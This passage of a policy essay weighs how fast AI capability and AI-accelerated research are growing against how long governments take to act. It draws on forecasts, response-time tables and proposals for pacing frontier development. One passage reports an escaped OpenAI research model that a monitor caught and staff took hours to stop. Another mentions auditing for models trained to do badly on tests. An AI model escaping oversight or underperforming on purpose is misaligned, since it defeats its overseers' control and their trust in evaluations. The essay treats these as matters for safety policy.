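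Models' scores on one benchmark rose from 1% to 70% in eight months, which is about six doublings. The score can't double again because the scale stops at 100%. A benchmark therefore has no lasting doubling time, and designers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

Computing power has neither problem, since it has no fixed ceiling and a doubling means the same thing in any year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. But chip sales measure only an input. They do not show what customers do with the chips, and they do not capture improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware.

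### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These doubling times could shrink if AI speeds up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out whether this had started. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

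The main published evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic trains its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

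The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

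METR is confident that growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

A small experiment suggests the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a program for training AI models run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times, but on a single task whose result is easy to measure.

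Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require speeding up research labour about tenfold. Models improve because developers use more computation and because researchers find ways to use it better. If computation grows no faster than before, researchers' improvements have to come more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, though Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

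Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in it showed little about the level of risk, partly because people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a more objective measure and reports that the company's engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but progress does not necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of code.

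Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the old rate, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

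In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and on 10 November it told them that it had met it. The second statement is partly a forecast, because expected progress can meet the threshold as well as observed progress, and the company said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

### Doublings per response period

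A response period can be expressed in doublings of the hazard. If institutions take *R* years to respond and the hazard doubles every *d* years, the number of doublings in the meantime is

*N* = *R*/*d*.

CFC output grew by 6 to 10% a year between 1950 and 1986, doubling every 7 to 12 years. At that rate, it would double once or twice in the 13 years between the 1974 warning and the Montreal Protocol. AI chip sales, which double every nine months, would double about 17 times in the same span.

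The same calculation works for other responses. The periods for the EU's AI Act run from the proposal of April 2021.

| Response | Length | Doublings at the growth rate of CFC output | Doublings at nine months (chip sales) | Doublings at four months (time horizons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | Under 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Guidelines on gene splicing | 3 years | 0.3–0.4 | 4 | 9 |
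| EU AI Act, to the duties on general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months | 0.4–0.6 | 6 | 13 |
| EU AI Act, to the last duties in 2028 | 7 years 3 months | 0.6–1.0 | 10 | 22 |
| Montreal Protocol | 13 years | 1.1–1.8 | 17 | 39 |

The EU took a third as long to impose its first duties on general-purpose AI models as the world took to reach an agreement on ozone. Yet AI, measured by chip sales, went through more than three times as many doublings in that time as CFCs did before the ozone agreement. For AI to go through no more doublings than CFCs did, a government would have to get from warning to agreement in 10 to 16 months.

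The table compares speeds and does not describe what happened to either technology. CFC emissions were roughly level from 1975 to 1984, so the real figure for ozone is less than one doubling. AI chip sales grew much faster in 2023 than they do now, and time horizons grew more slowly before 2024. No one expects chip sales to double 17 more times, because that would multiply annual sales by about 130,000, and buyers would run short of money and electricity long before then.

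Doubling CFC emissions roughly doubled the harm, but no such rule links chips or time horizons to harm. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no measure on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. A model might double its exam score without becoming more dangerous, while another might improve slightly and complete an attack that had always failed at the last step.

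### Whether faster change means a wider gap

It is tempting to read the table as proof that safeguards must fall ever further behind, but this does not follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the gap between capability and control as

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control).

The first term stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. The second is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand those systems, monitor them and stop them. The gap widens only while the first term grows faster than the second:

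d*C*(AI)/d*t* > d*C*(control)/d*t*.

This condition concerns how much each side gains in a year, not how often it changes. Suppose new models add one unit of capability every four months, while a legislature passes a law every four years and each law adds 12 units of control. AI then changes 12 times as often as the law, yet each new law returns the gap to its original size.

Slow responses still matter in this example, because the gap grows by 12 units before each law. If the legislature took eight years, the gap would grow by 24 units, even if the law then closed it completely. How long the legislature takes determines how exposed people are while they wait, but whether the gap keeps growing in the long run depends on how much each law achieves.

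A law that is slow to pass can still achieve a lot if it covers future models. For example, a requirement to test every frontier model before release would apply to each new model without another vote, though the tests would need updating. Developers can also use AI to monitor AI, so some safeguards may improve along with the models.

Safeguards may have started with a large margin, so a widening gap does not prove that they are inadequate, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that capability and control have no common scale, so the equation helps people reason about the problem but cannot measure it.

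### Slow diffusion or a century in a decade

How much time institutions have depends on whether they need to keep pace with AI research or with people's adoption of AI. Two essays published in 2025 take opposite views on this.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and diffusion, the spread of those products into everyday use. Benchmarks mostly measure progress in the first stage, while most benefits and harms arise in the last, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories because owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy too. In their view, governments would then have time to watch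 how people use AI and correct mistakes, and would do better to make society resilient than to restrict the technology drastically.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon do most of the work of research. The number of AI researchers could then grow far faster than the number of human ones, and a century of technological change could happen in a decade, while institutions still worked at their old speed. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts about 31 hours. At that pace, a response that took thirteen years would have to cope with 130 years' worth of change.

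### The evidence of 2026

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work support Narayanan and Kapoor. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch's staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that models do better on benchmarks than in real work partly because benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade.

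*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. GPT-6.2 Astra's average was the same as its predecessor's, while Fable 5.2's was 17 points higher than the previous version's a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ widely in practical usefulness, and usefulness can jump from one version to the next.

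METR found a similar weakness in judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review this did not surprise him. If research depends on choosing good questions, AI may speed up the rest of the work without taking over all of it.

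Other evidence suggests that AI is diffusing faster than electric motors did. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Agents still fail most projects, but the share they complete has grown about sixfold.

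Use is growing too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Growth has since slowed, at least at Anthropic, where revenue rose 47% in the third quarter after 144% in the second, according to Fortune. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. But revenue may rise long before customers have reorganised their work around AI.

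AI can also matter without being adopted everywhere. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can make good use of the best models. Their benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance but covers cybersecurity, biology and AI research, where the gravest warnings also apply. AI could therefore spread slowly through the whole economy while rapidly changing the fields where rapid change would be most dangerous. The best model scores only 12% on the benchmark, so that change still has some way to go.

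MacAskill and Moorhouse can cite METR's assessment as the first good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But it shows a twofold speed-up on one kind of task at one company, while their scenario needs a tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole. Cotra's calculation suggests that would be hard to reach. If making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of software progress, fields that depend on clinical trials or new factories should speed up less. However, Cotra expects the effect to compound as models improve, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

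So far, the evidence on the economy favours Narayanan and Kapoor, while the evidence from inside the AI companies is moving towards MacAskill and Moorhouse. A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff, which gives regulators time to write rules. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for customers, so rules on that use have to keep up with the developer's own pace. About three months after saying "not yet", Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold.

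## Estimating the time left under short and long AI forecasts

Current forecasts of when AI will match or replace human experts range from next year to the next century. Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but much of the spread arises because they are predicting different events. Any estimate of whether governments will act in time therefore has to specify which event they must act before.

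### Which event a forecast is about

Most forecasts are about one of three events: automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who now build AI; AGI; or a broad economic effect, such as a change in most jobs or in economic growth.

Even a careful survey can produce dates decades apart for nearly the same event. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116, 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time that economic deployment takes. But as AI Impacts defined them, both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers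 really expected people to build such AI and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". The researchers were probably just more cautious when the question mentioned jobs.

Governments may need to act before any of the three. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. AI that improves AI could make later advances arrive sooner. Rules on letting AI run its own development have to be in force before any developer allows it, whereas governments can write rules on retraining workers once jobs start to disappear.

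### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Some of the shortest and most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for the work.

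They used three methods, based on METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. They prefer uplift. Let *u* be the uplift today, *U* the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and *d* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles. The wait is then

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The date depends heavily on these estimates. If *d* is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the wait ends in November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, it ends in spring 2030.

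After weighing all three methods and other evidence, the forecasters gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their forecasts much earlier, mainly because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

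The forecasters' simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their main model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That median deserves less trust because the runs they kept were the model's most extreme. The chance of this much acceleration was below 4% even in the model's most aggressive version, and the forecasters admit they don't know where the model went wrong. The extrapolations avoid this problem, but several depend on what Anthropic and its staff report about their own work.

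Both sets of forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### Longer forecasts and sceptics

A simpler model gives a later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's model uses 33. The paper criticizes the larger model because changing one parameter, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2032 forecast was made in February, before METR's study of Anthropic.

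*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The 2023 survey of researchers gave a later date, 2047, but its answers are now three years old. Each researcher gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts calculated the date by fitting a curve to each set of answers and combining the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts has since released a survey from 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

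AI laboratory leaders expect AGI much sooner than most researchers do. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. Anthropic officially forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff surveyed expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. People inside the companies see unreleased models, but they also have money and careers at stake.

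Sceptics doubt that today's methods lead to AGI at all. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Someone could hold that view and still expect AGI soon by another route. Others accept that models will keep doing better on tests but think the tests are weak evidence of general ability, so rising scores will not settle the dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this view of tests as a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of the AI company Mechanize, who have longer timelines.

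### How earlier forecasts moved and fared

Forecasts have moved by years within months, in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 that November. A year later, Lifland's group thought AI might automate all white-collar work before 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. By August, it had moved to November 2027. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 gave 2060, while those it surveyed in 2023 gave 2047.

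Such changes are easy to misreport. In October 2026 Voss wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But 2027 had been the most likely year in *AI 2027*, not the median, and the 2034 forecast was already nine months old.

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on political events, underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

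The largest errors were in mathematics. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 28 years earlier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a separate panel of experts gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Most of that panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than the laboratory leaders had warned of.

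Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had settled five famous predictions and marked four as missed, including claims about 2025 by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The two verdicts are compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. For a government planning a law, a one-year error matters much less than researchers' 28-year error about mathematics.

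*AI 2027* also predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, their group's estimate was 70 to 90%.

This record is a reason to take short forecasts seriously, but not to assume that every forecast is too slow. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Superforecasters' long-run answers were also inconsistent. When asked directly in an earlier tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. But when researchers put some of the superforecasters' own estimates into a model based on computing power, it gave a 53% chance, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

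### The calculation

Let *T* be the time from now until the chosen AI event, and *A* the time until adequate action. The quantity sought is the probability that *A* is less than *T*. Suppose each has the same chance of happening every year, and neither affects the other. If *m*_T and *m*_A are the median remaining times, then

P(*A* < *T*) = *m*_T / (*m*_T + *m*_A).

If an event has the same chance of happening every year, its rate is inversely proportional to its median waiting time. So if the median wait is three years for action and six for AI, action is twice as likely as AI to come first, which gives it a two-thirds chance.

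Three illustrations show how the answer varies:

- If action takes 13 years and AI four, the chance of acting in time is 4/17, or about 24%.
- If action takes 13 years and AI 20, it is 20/33, or about 61%.
- If action takes three years and AI four, it is 4/7, or about 57%.

Cutting the response from 13 years to three therefore helps almost as much as having 16 more years before the AI event.

The next table repeats the calculation with the forecasts above, counting from the end of 2026. It uses the response times for the gene-splicing guidelines (three years) and the Montreal Protocol (13 years), and the median time to reach an adequate limit in eight historical cases (71 years), with unfinished cases counted at their minimum.

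| Forecast | Years left | Action in 3 years | Action in 13 years | Action in 71 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues | 1 | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| 99% automation of AI research in 2032, METR | 6 | 67% | 32% | 8% |
| AGI in the mid-2030s, markets and computing trends | 9 | 75% | 41% | 11% |
| Machines better at every task in 2047, survey of 2023 | 21 | 88% | 62% | 23% |
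| Machines better at every occupation in 2116, same survey | 90 | 97% | 87% | 56% |

With a response time of 13 years, the chance of acting in time ranges from 7% to 87%, depending on the AI forecast. Someone unsure which forecast to believe should average the percentages, not the years. Weighting an AI event in four years and one in 20 equally gives a 42% chance, while using the average of 12 years gives 48%.

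It is also unclear how much of the 13 years has already passed, because historical lead times are measured from the warning, while *m*_A is measured from today. If the warning was the Bletchley summit of 2023, ten years remain, and the chance in the first illustration rises from 24% to 29%. If it was Bostrom's 2014 book, one year remains, and the chance rises to 80%. The table does not subtract the years since either date, because no treaty is close.

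### What the formula leaves out

Assuming a constant yearly chance of AI arriving fits the 2023 survey well but Lifland's August forecast badly. The survey's median of 24 years would imply an 11% chance by 2027, close to the researchers' combined answer of 10%. Lifland's median of January 2030 would imply a 90% chance by about 2037, but Lifland put the 90% point in 2070. On that forecast, AI may take a very long time if it does not arrive soon. A curve through Lifland's three dates gives a 13-year response about a third of a chance of coming before AI, while the formula gives a fifth.

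Responses are not equally likely each year either. Governments need time to draft and negotiate, so they rarely finish in the first year, and they tend to act in bursts after disasters. Suppose adequate action takes at least two years, with the median still at three. If AI is forecast in four years, the chance of acting in time barely changes from 57%. If AI is forecast in one year, the chance halves from 25% to about 12%. If a response always took exactly 13 years, the chance under the four-year forecast would fall from 24% to 11%. The formula therefore overstates the chance when AI is close and institutions need a minimum time to act. A burst of legislation could have the opposite effect, but governments can't count on one.

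AI progress also produces warnings, so *A* and *T* are not independent. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to control them. That October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

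If fast progress frightened governments into acting in three years instead of 13, their chance of acting in time under a four-year forecast would rise from 24% to 57%. That is almost the same as the 61% chance with a 13-year response and a 20-year forecast.

How much notice people get depends on whether AI improves gradually or suddenly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. They found steady improvement across many tasks at once and little sign of sudden jumps. Success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to more than 70% in a little over a year. Gradual improvement gives office workers and their governments some notice, but it is less reassuring about automated AI research, which could speed up inside a company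 before outsiders see the results.

Warnings may also fail to speed up the response. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposed slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought getting companies and countries to slow the race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

The formula also leaves out partial action, because it treats a response as either adequate or absent. Reporting rules and safety tests can reduce the danger without removing it, and they tend to arrive sooner. Under a four-year forecast, a three-year measure has a 57% chance of arriving in time, compared with 24% for a 13-year treaty. The 76% chance that the treaty arrives too late includes futures in which weaker rules are enough or the AI event turns out to be harmless, so it is not the probability of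 disaster.

Finally, an early response can delay *T*. If a temporary limit on development extended the time left from four years to eight, the chance of completing a 13-year response would rise from 24% to 38%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no such limits, but its forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice, *T* would come later than forecast.

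If the chances stay constant over time, a delay of *k* years between a law's adoption and its enforcement also multiplies the result by 2^(−*k*/*m*_T). A two-year delay lowers the result in the first illustration from 24% to 17%.

### Whether twenty years would be enough

People who accept long forecasts can argue that the world has time to repeat its success with ozone. If the 13 years began today, governments would sign a treaty in 2039. An adequate limit, which took 16 to 18 years for CFCs, would follow by 2044, three years before the researchers' date of 2047. Governments would also start further ahead than they were in 1974, because they already have an international scientific assessment and several laws to build on.

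The strongest reply is that ozone was one of the quick cases. For six of the eight hazards compared earlier, an adequate limit took more than 20 years or still has not come. Much of the delay over leaded gasoline came before any official body had confirmed the warning, and optimists can point out that AI has passed that stage. But even after confirmation, the American ban took 23 years, and asbestos took longer.

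Under a 20-year forecast, the history that pessimists cite is a reason to start now, but it does not show that action will fail. Long forecasts are less reassuring than they used to be. Forecasters have badly underestimated recent progress in fields such as mathematics, and the researchers' 2047 date is for machines that outperform people at everything, so automated AI research could come much earlier.

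The formula gives even odds only when the two medians are equal. Anyone who accepts METR's date of 2032 for automated AI research would therefore have to expect adequate action within six years to have an even chance. The EU's AI Act will have taken seven years from proposal to full application.

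## Shortening the response or slowing the technology

A government that expects to act too late on AI can speed up its own response, slow AI development, or do both. In the formula for the chance of acting in time, *m*_T/(*m*_T + *m*_A), only the ratio of the two waiting times matters. Halving the response time therefore helps exactly as much as doubling the time left:

| Median time until the AI event | Action in 13 years | Action in 6.5 years | Action in 3 years |
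|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 24% | 38% | 57% |
| 6 years | 32% | 48% | 67% |
| 8 years | 38% | 55% | 73% |

### Where a response loses time

A response has five stages. Somebody detects the hazard, officials accept the evidence, governments agree on what to do, regulators write detailed rules, and companies comply. Each can take months or decades:

| Stage | Time taken in earlier cases | What could shorten it |
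|---|---|---|
| Detecting | About six years for the ozone hole | Regular measurements, inspectors inside companies |
| Accepting | Two years for CFCs, 32 for asbestos | Standing scientific panels, agreed triggers |
| Agreeing | Five months after Chernobyl, 11 years for CFCs | Drafts held ready, standing powers |
| Writing rules | Over three years for the EU's first AI standard | Standards prepared alongside the law |
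| Complying | Nine years from the Montreal Protocol to the final CFC deadline in industrial countries | Trial runs, auditors chosen beforehand |

AI companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI, which slows detection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. These figures could reveal an acceleration before any new model went on sale, provided outsiders could check them.

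An agreed trigger is a decision made in advance, such as a promise to stop training if a model passes a certain test. It settles how much evidence is enough before the evidence arrives, but people can still argue about the measurement. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration fell just short of the threshold it had set.

Preparing draft rules and legal powers in advance has the best record of shortening the response. The Chernobyl conventions, which built on existing guidelines, took less time than the later treaty on reactor safety, which took eight years but also required more of governments. The American government needed no new law to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, because it already had the power to control exports. Ozone negotiators similarly let members tighten limits without a new treaty.

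Rule-writing can undo these gains. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. It also criticises a proposed framework under which a federal centre would test frontier models before release, but developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The deadline would keep a slow centre from holding up companies, but if the centre had too few staff, models could be released before it finished testing them.

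Acting quickly has its own risks. A measure drafted for one danger may not fit the next, and officials can use a standing power on weak evidence or against a company they dislike. Stopping a hasty measure may not undo its harm, as with the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. Quick measures are safer if they expire unless renewed.

### Whether AI can speed up institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. AI could also help institutions act faster, and it already helps detect problems. In September 2026, an automated monitor caught OpenAI's escaped research model within minutes, but staff took hours to stop it.

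Auditing is a promising next use for AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that AI could review a developer's research for signs that the company had trained a model to do badly on tests. A company might also trust an AI auditor with its secrets more readily than a human one, because the AI's memory can be wiped afterwards.

There is less reason to expect AI to help much with reaching agreement, which is often the longest stage. The Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons failed because neither side would go first, and faster drafting would not have changed that. AI could help negotiators find compromises or check compliance, but it could also help opponents produce objections. Current models are also weak at the judgment regulators need, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work.

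### Proposals to pace AI development

To "pace" AI is to control when models above a given capability appear. The AI Futures Project describes four ways for the American government to do this, starting with the simplest:

1. Pause improvements to frontier models, for example by making developers use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
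3. Let developers use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the risk of catastrophe that each company may cause, for example at 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group prefers the fourth in principle because it rewards safety directly, but admits that it depends on subjective estimates. It also calls 1% a month enormously high compared with the American limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should start once AI can fully automate programming. Some would start now and others wouldn't, but all want trials. They wrote the proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

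The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step and had begun working with such evaluators by November. The second step needs government support because the law limits what competitors can agree among themselves.

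In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that included "speed limits" on AI improving itself, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with developers proving their safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

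These proposals come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that held every company in its current position would suit the leader. This is a good reason to let regulators decide, but it does not make the case for slowing down wrong.

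### The dispute over perplexity

Any limit on capability requires a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one for the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

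Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity that no model may go below until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, on OpenAI's test data.

OpenAI published the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The measure therefore shows a recent acceleration, and it has stayed useful while many benchmarks became too easy for models.

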